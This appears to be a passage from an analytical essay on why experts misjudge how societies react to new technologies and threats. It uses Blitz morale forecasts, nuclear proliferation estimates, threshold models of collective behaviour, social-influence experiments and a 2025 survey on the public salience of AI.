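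The mass raids on London began in September 1940. In a later chapter, *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reports that the number of people attending hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses fell during the bombing. Suicides also fell, and drunkenness fell by more than half. Workers whose homes became permanently uninhabitable lost only about six days' work on average. Fewer people left Greater London during nine months of air attack than in the few weeks around the outbreak of war a year earlier, when no bombs were falling.

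The bombing was much lighter than officials had feared. Wootton (1950), in *The War and the People*, joked that the forecasts seemed to fit "the next war but one". The psychiatrists could therefore say that their scenario never happened. Titmuss himself concedes that the fears might have looked more reasonable if the attack had come as early and as heavily as expected.

However, the psychiatrists had predicted a ratio of three psychiatric casualties to every person killed or wounded. Bodmin Keep's *The Blitz* gives figures of 40,000 civilian deaths and 139,000 wounded. At that ratio, there would have been about 540,000 psychiatric casualties from the bombing that did happen. Nothing on that scale appeared in the hospitals, so the lighter bombing can't fully explain the forecast's error.

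Later historians have questioned whether most people who suffered went to hospital. Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) re-examined the medical evidence in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* and found little sign that admissions for mental illness rose much, but they thought some distress might have appeared as physical complaints, such as stomach pain without an ulcer. Civilians also had little to gain from going into hospital. Croft (2016) adds that doctors at the time disagreed about how common neurosis was, and that official statements and policy helped create the story that the population had few psychological disorders.

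The psychiatrists were therefore clearly wrong to predict a collapse that would overwhelm the hospitals, but how much people suffered is uncertain. This uncertainty matters for any forecast of how people will react to a technology, because a count of "mass neurosis" depends on who seeks help and what the doctor writes down.

The psychiatrists' expertise seems to have misled them. They had learned about the strain of bombardment mainly from soldiers in the previous war, sometimes only from those who had broken down. They reasoned that civilians would do worse because they lacked a soldier's uniform, training and group to belong to. According to Titmuss, they expected people under bombing to behave like frightened children. They underestimated how much civilians would organise themselves, look after their families and find ways to sleep.

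Better evidence was available before the war. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, which had been bombed during the Spanish civil war, told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in severe mental illness and that hysteria was very rare. A forecast that Londoners would react as people in Barcelona had would have been more accurate than the specialists' forecast.

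Barcelona also shows how simple extrapolation can go wrong. In 1938 the officials responsible for air-raid precautions raised their estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, based on a few raids on the city that March. About six months later they received figures for almost the whole war, which gave only 17. Neither calculation required a theory about human behaviour. The first estimate was so high because the officials extrapolated from some of the worst days.

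### Nuclear weapons

Governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons, so forecasts of their spread are forecasts of an institutional response. Forecasters mostly expected far more governments to build them than actually did. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 1966 the British analyst Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. At the start of 2026 nine states had nuclear weapons, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Europe Sun's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

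Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts about the spread of nuclear weapons. Overall, the forecasts were much too pessimistic, and those by independent experts were worse than the agencies'. One forecast, by Beaton, named 24 countries that might join the nuclear powers by 1995. Only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up.

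Yusuf attributes the early errors mainly to forecasters paying too much attention to whether a country could build a bomb and too little to whether it wanted one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. He was simply extrapolating from three or four cases. Over the next few decades, many countries became able to build a bomb but did not build one.

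Some officials were already looking at motives. In February 1963, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum that rated how much various countries wanted nuclear weapons. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reprints the ratings. The table below compares them with what happened in 18 of the countries, leaving out only France, which had already tested a bomb.

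| Motivation according to McNamara in 1963 | Countries | Later built nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| High, or moderate to high | China, Israel, Egypt | China, Israel |
| Low or very low, but dependent on China | India, Japan | India |
| Moderate, low, very low or unclear | 13 others, including Canada, Sweden and West Germany | None |

These ratings were far more useful than a list of countries with enough engineers, because they identified the countries most likely to build a bomb and correctly identified what might lead India to change its policy. In July 1963 the CIA added that India would come under strong domestic pressure to start a weapons programme once China had exploded a device, especially after Prime Minister Nehru was gone. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India tested one in 1974, although India had been secretly working towards one for years.

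The table covers only 18 countries and gives no rating for South Africa, which McNamara mentioned elsewhere in the memorandum. Still, the ratings support Pool's method of reasoning from mechanisms. They also help explain why the specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study did so well on the same subject. The public heard little of this reasoning, because Kennedy gave the alarming total without distinguishing countries that wanted a bomb from those that could merely make one.

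Forecasters were poor at predicting when countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even when they named the right countries. Five days before the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Almost nobody expected India to declare itself a nuclear power when it did, in 1998. Yusuf notes that every country that eventually acquired the weapons had been on a list of suspects, but some of the lists were very long, which makes this record less impressive.

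### Warnings that change the outcome

Defenders of the nuclear forecasts can reasonably reply that so few countries may have built the bomb because the warnings frightened governments into stopping its spread. A forecast that prompts action can be correct about what would have happened otherwise and still look foolish afterwards.

Let $q$ be the chance of a bad outcome if nobody acts, $a$ the chance that a warning leads someone to act, and $e$ the share of cases in which action prevents the outcome. The chance of the outcome after the warning is

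$$P = q(1 - ae)$$

If $q$ is 60%, $a$ is 80% and $e$ is 75%, the result is 24%. A forecaster who says "60% unless we act" and one who says "24%" could agree about everything. But a forecaster who says "60%" without mentioning the condition can claim success either way, by taking credit for preventing the outcome if it doesn't happen and for predicting it if it does.

This defence is easier to judge in a particular case if we know whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. McNamara did, in a memorandum about the spread of nuclear weapons "with and without a Test Ban Agreement". Beaton also said that arms control might reverse the course he described. Kennedy's public warning, however, became famous as a number with no condition attached.

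Officials also have to have acted on the warning. Lavoy writes that fear of proliferation led the Kennedy administration to seek a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which would make a weapons programme slower and more expensive. The administration also proposed a shared nuclear force for Europe, which was never created, and considered bombing China's nuclear facilities. Under President Johnson, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons became a top priority.

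The hardest part is showing that the action worked. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied what happened after China's nuclear test in 1964, when many people feared that its neighbours would follow. Only India acquired a nuclear arsenal in response. Miller argues that the spread was limited largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop it. In his slides for a 2015 talk, *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, he adds that a credible threat of American sanctions has deterred countries within the US sphere since the 1970s.

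Others think Miller gives American policy too much credit. In a discussion of his work published by ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, one critic complains that he neglects the Soviet Union's role. Another says American officials were already quite worried before 1964 that one country would follow another in building nuclear weapons. If so, China's test can't fully explain why the United States began to take the problem more seriously.

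A 1985 American intelligence assessment supports both sides. It concluded that developing countries' incentives to build nuclear weapons "have not been as strong as once thought", so earlier forecasts had misjudged what governments wanted. It also judged that building a bomb had become more costly and less rewarding, partly because of international efforts to prevent it.

The warnings probably explain some of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome, but not why most of the extra countries on the longest lists didn't acquire nuclear weapons. McNamara had already rated Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands as having little interest in them, so Kennedy's speech probably had little to do with their restraint. The warnings are a much more plausible explanation for West Germany's restraint, because McNamara rated its motivation as moderate and it relied on the United States for protection.

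British officials planned to evacuate children and organised help for people who lost their homes in air raids, partly because they feared panic. Titmuss thinks that evacuation and shelters helped people cope, because they knew they could leave even if they stayed. Some of the calm of 1940 may therefore have been due to preparations made by officials who had predicted panic.

But the same fears also led to bad policy. The government was reluctant to encourage the use of deep shelters because it worried that people would develop a "deep shelter mentality" and refuse to come out. Londoners took over the Underground stations anyway in September 1940, and the government gave way. At the peak, only about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a station or public shelter. If the government had acted on its forecast and sent soldiers to clear the stations, it might have caused some of the disorder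 it expected.

A warning can even encourage the thing it warns about. According to an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, predicting a rush for nuclear weapons in the Middle East could give countries there an excuse to start one. The formula above omits this effect because it assumes that action can only lower the risk. A government therefore has to consider who will hear a forecast and how they will respond.

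### Recurring errors and hindsight

These cases suggest that forecasters tend to make three mistakes. They assume that people will use a new technology as they used the old one, expect the public to panic, and forget that people will do something about a threat. All three seem plausible, but any collection of famous failures will seem to have a pattern.

Dan Luu ran into this problem when he graded the predictions of well-known futurists. He started with Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew. All of them had poor records, so he had to pick accurate forecasters from memory for comparison. These forecasters mostly had deep knowledge of their subject, which supports Pool, but Luu acknowledges that choosing them this way could have biased the result.

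Grading predictions also requires judgement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked the list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for this figure and got 7%. Readers could reasonably dispute many of the individual grades, but a gap that large shows that a published success rate is of little use without the grader's rules.

A good deal of anecdotal evidence supports the claim that people expect new technologies to serve old uses. Evans (2017) observes in *Asking the wrong questions* that 1950s science fiction shows 1950s society with robots added. Passengers queue for paper tickets to board a spaceship, and the pilots are all men. Evans's grandfather predicted much of the modern world but couldn't imagine why his daughter wanted a job.

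Wise's results partly test whether people generally expect too little change, because he didn't restrict himself to famous mistakes. If people did, predictions of no change should have been less accurate than predictions of change, but the two were about equally accurate. Science-fiction writers may still have made this mistake, since people rarely write down what they take for granted, and unstated assumptions can't be graded as predictions. But the results do suggest that an adviser shouldn't automatically expect greater change in order to avoid it.

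There is better evidence that experts expect people to cope badly. The air-raid forecast is famous because it failed so completely, so on its own it proves little. The forecasts that Hutcherson and colleagues collected from scientists in 2020 are a more useful test, because they were recorded before anyone knew the outcome. They were also too pessimistic. Two shocks eighty years apart are a small sample, and neither was a consumer technology, but the experts erred in the same direction both times.

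Panic does sometimes happen. During the First World War, a rush to an air-raid shelter in the East End of London killed 14 people, and the Air Staff included them in the figures behind its estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs. Planners were right to think about crowds at station entrances, but they wrongly treated a crush in one place as a sign of how a whole city would behave for months.

Of the three errors, the failure to allow for counter-measures is probably the most useful to know about, because an adviser can look for it before the outcome is known. When the Air Staff estimated 50 casualties per ton of bombs, it assumed that the number of people within reach of them would stay the same, although many would leave after the first raids. A critic could have pointed this out in 1924, just as someone could have asked a reformer in 1900 what burglars would do once they had telephones.

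Hindsight can also make counter-measures look weaker or stronger than they are. Miller observes that American sanctions have usually failed once imposed, because the countries that feared them most had already given up their nuclear plans. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would therefore wrongly conclude that sanctions don't work. But it would also be wrong to credit sanctions for every country without a bomb, since many never wanted one.

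## Why collective reactions are hard to predict

When experts misjudge how a society will react, they may have forecast badly, or the reaction may have been impossible to predict from what people knew at the time. Governments need to know which, because better forecasters would help only in the first case. The argument for unpredictability starts with Watts's point that people copy one another.

### Protests and thresholds

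In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explains how copying can magnify a small accident. A person's threshold for joining a protest is the number of other people who have to join first. Someone with little to lose may have a threshold of 0 and start alone, while someone who fears losing a job may wait for 80 others. The same idea applies to strikes, buying a new product or walking out of a boring lecture.

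In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before they will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the protest would end with one protester.

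The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so the two crowds would look the same in an opinion poll. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

If $r_t$ is the share of the crowd protesting at step $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

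The protest stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Where this first happens depends on how many people have each threshold, which a forecaster can't work out from the average threshold alone.

A real crowd is unlikely to have exactly one person at every threshold, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of protesters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

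Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose 1% of a city's people have each whole-number threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody willing to start, and a further 14% chance of containing one such person but nobody willing to be second. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one protester, even though a crowd that matched the city exactly would all join in. Two cities whose residents hold identical opinions about robo-taxis could still react in opposite ways.

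Friendships make collective reactions even harder to predict. Someone who joins a protest only once 50% of the crowd has joined will stay out if 48 of 100 people are protesting. But if this person gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of the 20 friends present have joined, the protest seems to include 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

Some crowds are less sensitive to small changes than others. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, the protest rarely grew beyond five or ten people. The crowd in which everyone had joined before friendships were added was much less stable, and with friendships it most often produced a single protester. In this model, then, some groups are easy to predict, but groups near a tipping point are not. A forecaster who knows only the average opinion can't tell which kind of group they are dealing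 with.

### Does a little randomness help?

Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly, so someone who needs 30 others will never join 29. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act out of turn. If $T$ is a person's threshold and $L$ is the percentage already taking part, the chance of joining is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m(T-L)}}$$

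where a larger $m$ means that people follow their thresholds more strictly. At their usual setting of $m = 0.2$, someone with a threshold of 30% has a 50% chance of taking part when 30% are doing so, and a 12% chance when only 20% are.

In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations of crowds at Granovetter's tipping point, a little randomness in individual behavior made turnout easier to predict. In crowds of 100 with strict thresholds, where each person joined only once enough others had, about a quarter of the protests reached nearly everyone and the rest fizzled out, so the final turnout had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With a little randomness, practically every protest reached everyone, because somebody eventually filled each gap in the thresholds by joining early. The effect was stronger in crowds of 1,000, but groups of ten remained hard to predict.

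The same randomness made other groups less predictable. Some simulated groups had so few people willing to start a protest that they reliably did nothing when everyone followed their threshold exactly. When people could sometimes depart from their thresholds, a few occasionally joined by chance at about the same time and set off a protest that nobody had reason to expect. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

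These are simulations, so they can't show how often real crowds behave like this. But they weaken the argument that one missing person could decide how a whole country reacts to a technology. The argument is more convincing for a small group, such as a dozen taxi drivers deciding whether to block a street.

### Hidden opinions

In Granovetter's model, a forecaster who knew everyone's threshold could work out what would happen. Forecasters rarely know this, partly because people hide their views, as Timur Kuran argued about eastern Europe. In his model, set out in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a person with private opinion $x$ chooses a public position $y$ to maximise

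$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

$R$ is the benefit to the person's reputation, including any rewards and punishments, and $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest. Siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as more people do it. Many people who dislike the government will therefore support it in public while the opposition looks weak.

In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government openly, so the country looks just like one whose people are content. If people come to expect that more than 20% of the population, weighted by influence, will support the opposition, its support grows until everyone has switched. If they expect less, its support falls back to zero.

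A revolt can surprise the people in it because they know their own opinions but not how many others share them, and whether they act depends on what others do. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the tsar fell within weeks. In 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

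The people who failed to foresee the revolutions Kuran studied had every reason to get the answer right, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their failure. However, Kuran deliberately chose revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so his cases can show how a surprise happens but not what share of revolts are surprises.

He also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the government has fallen, people can safely reveal old grievances, and many exaggerate how early they turned against it. Historians then find plenty of causes, and past forecasters look more foolish than they were, since much of the evidence against their forecasts came out only after the revolution.

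Hidden opinions make collective reactions hard to predict partly because forecasters lack data on them. Kuran defines a private opinion as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, so an anonymous survey that people trust could uncover it. For example, a taxi company could ask its drivers whether they would strike over robo-taxis, and how many colleagues would have to strike first. But publishing the answers might start the strike by showing drivers how many others were willing.

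The sociologist Charles Kurzman (2004) gives a more pessimistic account of Iran in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*. He argues that during the revolution many people didn't know what they would do. They kept asking relatives and strangers about their plans, and decided based on the answers. A cement factory worker recalled speaking up only once he was sure that the people were against the Shah. Even a perfectly anonymous survey can't reveal a decision that someone hasn't made yet.

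Kurzman also cites surveys of a Dutch union, the West German anti-nuclear movement and the East German revolution of 1989. In all of them, people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to protest. This fits the threshold model, although people keen to protest may overestimate how many others will come.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

A revolution happens only once, so it is hard to measure how much luck affected it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same small-scale social process several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

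Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so if a song succeeded in one and failed in another, the difference was due to chance.

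They ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second showed participants in the eight worlds a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group without download counts, with popular songs taking a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one. Success was also less predictable. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues took the difference in a song's market share between every pair of worlds and averaged the results:

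$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share of downloads in world $j$, and $W$ is the number of worlds. If a song had shares of 1%, 3% and 8% in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 points, and its score would be about 4.7. The average score was higher when people could see download counts, and higher still when the songs were listed in order of popularity.

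Quality still affected how well a song did. The researchers measured quality by a song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts, so it meant appeal to these listeners rather than artistic merit. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A good judge of music could therefore have ruled out some outcomes but not named the winner.

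Salganik and colleagues conclude that when people influence one another, prediction has limits that no amount of skill or information can remove. These limits apply to forecasts made before anyone has chosen a song, not to forecasts based on early download counts.

Telling people that something is popular can also make it popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking came true over time.

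Findings about songs may not apply to whole societies. Participants risked almost nothing by downloading a song, while a person deciding whether to trust a robo-taxi has more reason to think independently. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who talk to one another.

### Predicting individual lives

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts later took part in a much larger test of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams tried to predict what had happened to American families by the time a child was 15 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The six outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job.

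The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than true forecasting. The organisers scored predictions for families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families the teams had seen. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting that average for everyone.

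The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well and beat many teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The model was therefore similar to a no-change forecast with a little background information.

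The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. Nearly every team predicted the same families well and the same few badly, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as an eviction. Poor technique by particular teams therefore can't explain much of the error.

The Challenge shows that researchers can study a subject for years, and publish more than 750 articles using the same data, without being able to predict individual cases. It doesn't show that societies are unpredictable. Bad luck in one family can cancel out good luck in another, so the total number of evictions may be steady even if nobody can predict which families will be evicted.

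How steady it is depends on whether the families' fortunes are linked. If each of $n$ families has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

Suppose each of a million families has a 10% chance of eviction. If the evictions are independent, the share of families evicted will typically be within 0.03 percentage points of 10%. With a correlation of just 0.01 between families, the typical error is 3 points, a hundred times larger. A recession can create such a correlation, and so can people copying one another. In the threshold model, which is the extreme case, the crowd can be unpredictable even though every person follows a simple rule.

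### When reactions are easier to predict

The number of protests may be predictable even where nobody can predict any particular one. Granovetter considers a city in which each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. The chance of avoiding a large riot is 90% with one incident but only 35% with ten. With 200 independent incidents across a country, a forecaster could expect about 20 large riots, and would usually be within about eight of the actual number.

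A national government can use such a forecast to decide how many police to train or how much compensation to set aside. The forecast is less useful to the mayor of one city. It also fails if a protest in one city inspires others, because the incidents are then no longer independent. Some of the reactions that matter most, such as a national ban, may happen only once or not at all.

Institutions can also weaken the effects of imitation. Kurzman notes that researchers find little bandwagon effect in routine elections, in contrast to protests. He distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the rules but not the result, from the confusion that follows when the rules seem to have changed. A scheduled vote on robo-taxi licences involves ordinary uncertainty, and forecasters can look up how similar votes went.

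Stable patterns of collective behavior can mislead experts. According to Kuran, French crowds rioted fairly often before 1789 but kept violence to a minimum and stayed out of certain districts, so the authorities saw riots as routine. Order depended on people believing that the police would enforce those limits. An expert who extrapolated from earlier riots would have made correct predictions for years but failed to predict the revolution.

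### Telling a limit from poor skill

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families Challenge to find out why the challenge's predictions of school grades had failed. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they divide the error into learning error, which comes from making poor use of the available data, and what they call irreducible error, which would remain even if the forecaster used those data perfectly.

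"Irreducible" sounds more final than it is, because it combines missing data with chance. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $f$ the forecast, $X$ the data the forecaster had, and $Z$ everything that anyone could have measured by then, including $X$. The expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{missing data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{poor skill}}$$

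The interviews revealed examples of both chance and missing data. One girl's grades collapsed after her father died unexpectedly, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. Another girl had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. A more detailed question might have improved that prediction.

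Lundberg and colleagues found many things that mattered, each in only a few families, such as an elderly neighbour who got one child ready for school. They didn't find a few extra questions that would have made the predictions much better overall. Asking about all of these things in a survey would reduce the missing data but make it harder to learn what each one does, because few families would share any particular combination. The problem is even worse for forecasters of societies, who have a handful of comparable technological shocks to learn from, rather than thousands of families. As Popper pointed out, what happens to a society also depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

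No one can observe the three parts of the error directly, but they leave different patterns.

| Pattern in the forecasting errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A simple rule chosen in advance does better over many questions | Poor skill |
| Forecasts are too high, or too low, in many unrelated cases | Poor skill |
| Some forecasters stay more accurate than others with the same information | Poor skill among the others |
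| Very different methods fail on the same cases, and pooling barely helps | Missing data or chance |
| Errors shrink when researchers add better measurements from the same date | Missing data |
| Errors stop shrinking as data and methods improve, and nearly identical groups end up far apart | Chance |

A fixed limit on predictability can explain why everyone forecasts badly, but not why experts repeatedly forecast less accurately than a trend line they could have used at the time. So many of the failures in the political and pandemic tournaments must be due to poor skill. The scientists' excessive pessimism in 2020 is weaker evidence of poor skill, because the outcomes they forecast all came from one pandemic. The errors in the Fragile Families study seem to come from missing data or chance. The differences between the music worlds are about as close to pure chance as researchers can get.

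For a new technology, the closest thing to parallel worlds would be several similar cities introducing it at about the same time. If their reactions differ and no earlier measurement explains why, better experts probably couldn't have predicted which city would revolt, though they could still have given sensible odds. *As good as it gets* cites a definition by the forecasting researchers Wright and Goodwin, under which an outcome is predictable only if forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities and the range of likely outcomes isn't too wide. Chance can widen the range, but an expert who is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60% is making an avoidable mistake.

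## Forecasts of how the public would respond to AI

Most forecasts of how people will react to AI concern 2027 or later, so nobody can score them yet. One exception is a survey that the website AI Digest opened in late 2024, which asked people to forecast AI progress and its effects by the end of 2025. It included a question about AI's public salience, or how high it ranks among the public's concerns. The forecasters expected salience to rise much more than it did.

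### The 2025 survey

The pollster Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI Digest asked what percentage would name computers or advances in technology by the end of 2025. It also asked about the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Revenue is a rough measure of adoption because it depends on how many people and firms pay for AI and how heavily they use it.

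Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the organisers to analyse the answers. The table compares the questions on revenue and salience with two about what AI systems could do.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of no-change forecast | Error of median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16.7 points | 0.7 points |
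| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.175 points | 1.375 points |

The median forecast of salience had nearly eight times the error of a no-change forecast. The survey had seven numerical questions, five of them about test scores. Salience was the only one on which a no-change forecast would have been more accurate than the forecasters.

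This result doesn't depend much on how the organisers measured salience. The starting value of 0.45% is the average for March to December 2024. Using the September to December average of 0.38% instead would put the no-change forecast 0.245 points out. Salience was lower in the later months, so extending the trend wouldn't have predicted a rise either. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Gallup's figure for December 2025 alone was 1%. Against that figure, the forecasters were 1 point out and the no-change forecast was about half a point out.

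All these numbers are tiny, which makes them noisy. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, and the typical sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.006 \times 0.994}{1000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or about a quarter of a percentage point. Averaging several months reduces the noise, but the small rise in 2025 could still be partly chance. The forecasters' error is too large for that. If 2% of Americans had thought technology was the top problem, about 20 people in each such poll would have named it.

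The survey's format may explain some of the error. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 90% chance that salience would stay at 0.5% and a 10% chance that some disaster would push it to 10%. The median of that forecast is 0.5%, but the average is 1.45%. Forecasters were supposed to give medians, so an answer closer to the average would have looked too high in a year without a disaster, even if the forecaster's beliefs were sensible.

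### Why they were wrong in opposite directions

The forecasters did beat the no-change forecast on revenue, with a 44% smaller error, but they predicted only about half of what the companies earned. Many wrote that they were extending past growth of two to three times a year. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, so the median forecast of $16 billion was only a little above the trend.

The forecast was too low partly because its starting value was too low. The survey's figure for OpenAI came from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the three companies' revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Tripling this would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

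Misreading the question was probably a smaller problem. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly meant the total for the year. Cotra, who forecast about $17 billion, confused the two but later decided that this hadn't mattered, because the forecast was a multiple of the survey's own starting figure.

The highest forecasts of AI's salience came from people who reasoned about causes. According to Epoch AI, some of those who forecast more than 5% expected public attention to jump as AI took jobs and worries about its safety spread. For that to happen, AI has to improve, employers have to cut jobs, people have to blame AI for the cuts, and they have to consider it a bigger problem than inflation or immigration. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance given the ones before, there would be a 24% chance of all four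 happening.

The salience of AI depends partly on how much people worry about other issues. Someone can become much more worried about AI and still tell Gallup that the top problem is the cost of living. A forecaster therefore has to predict what else will be in the news, and knowledge of AI doesn't help with that.

Most people probably thought less carefully than this. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, expecting attention to grow but stay low. It compares the result to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their technology. The revenue forecasts complicate this explanation, because the same technologists underestimated how much people would pay for AI.

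A simpler explanation is that the forecasters had a steep trend to extend for revenue and nothing similar for salience. Extrapolation brought their forecasts close to the actual results on test scores, and less close on revenue. The salience data suggested almost no change, but the forecasters predicted a larger one.

### Who the forecasters were

AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

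The survey's respondents were experts on AI, or close to it, but not on public opinion. They were also unusually worried about AI and may have expected other people to start worrying too. If so, political scientists or pollsters might have done better on the same question, but the survey can't show this.

There is a little evidence of individual skill. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three members of its staff, who came 10th, 16th and 41st overall, did particularly well on salience compared with other forecasters. Cotra came third overall but still forecast too large a rise. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast later. Its last estimate for the same question, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, was 1.15%, which was much closer to the outcome than the survey's median but further from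 it than the no-change forecast.

One question over one year isn't enough to show whether experts are generally bad at predicting salience. But the error resembles the political and pandemic results, in which people's forecasts offered the least improvement over simple rules when a series was changing slowly.

### Attention and attitudes in 2026

Forecasters still expect AI to become more salient to the public. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was 2%, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more. In July 2026, 96 forecasters on the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* collectively estimated 11.7% for January 2028.

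The Metaculus estimate is about 12 times Gallup's figure for December 2025, and would put AI in the same range as the country's largest worries. One participant noted that inflation stood at 9% and immigration at 14%, even though people could name more than one problem. The main arguments participants posted, however, were all reasons to expect a low number, including that the public "has no idea about technology". The January 2028 result will be a clear test between the Metaculus estimate and the no-change forecast of about 1%.

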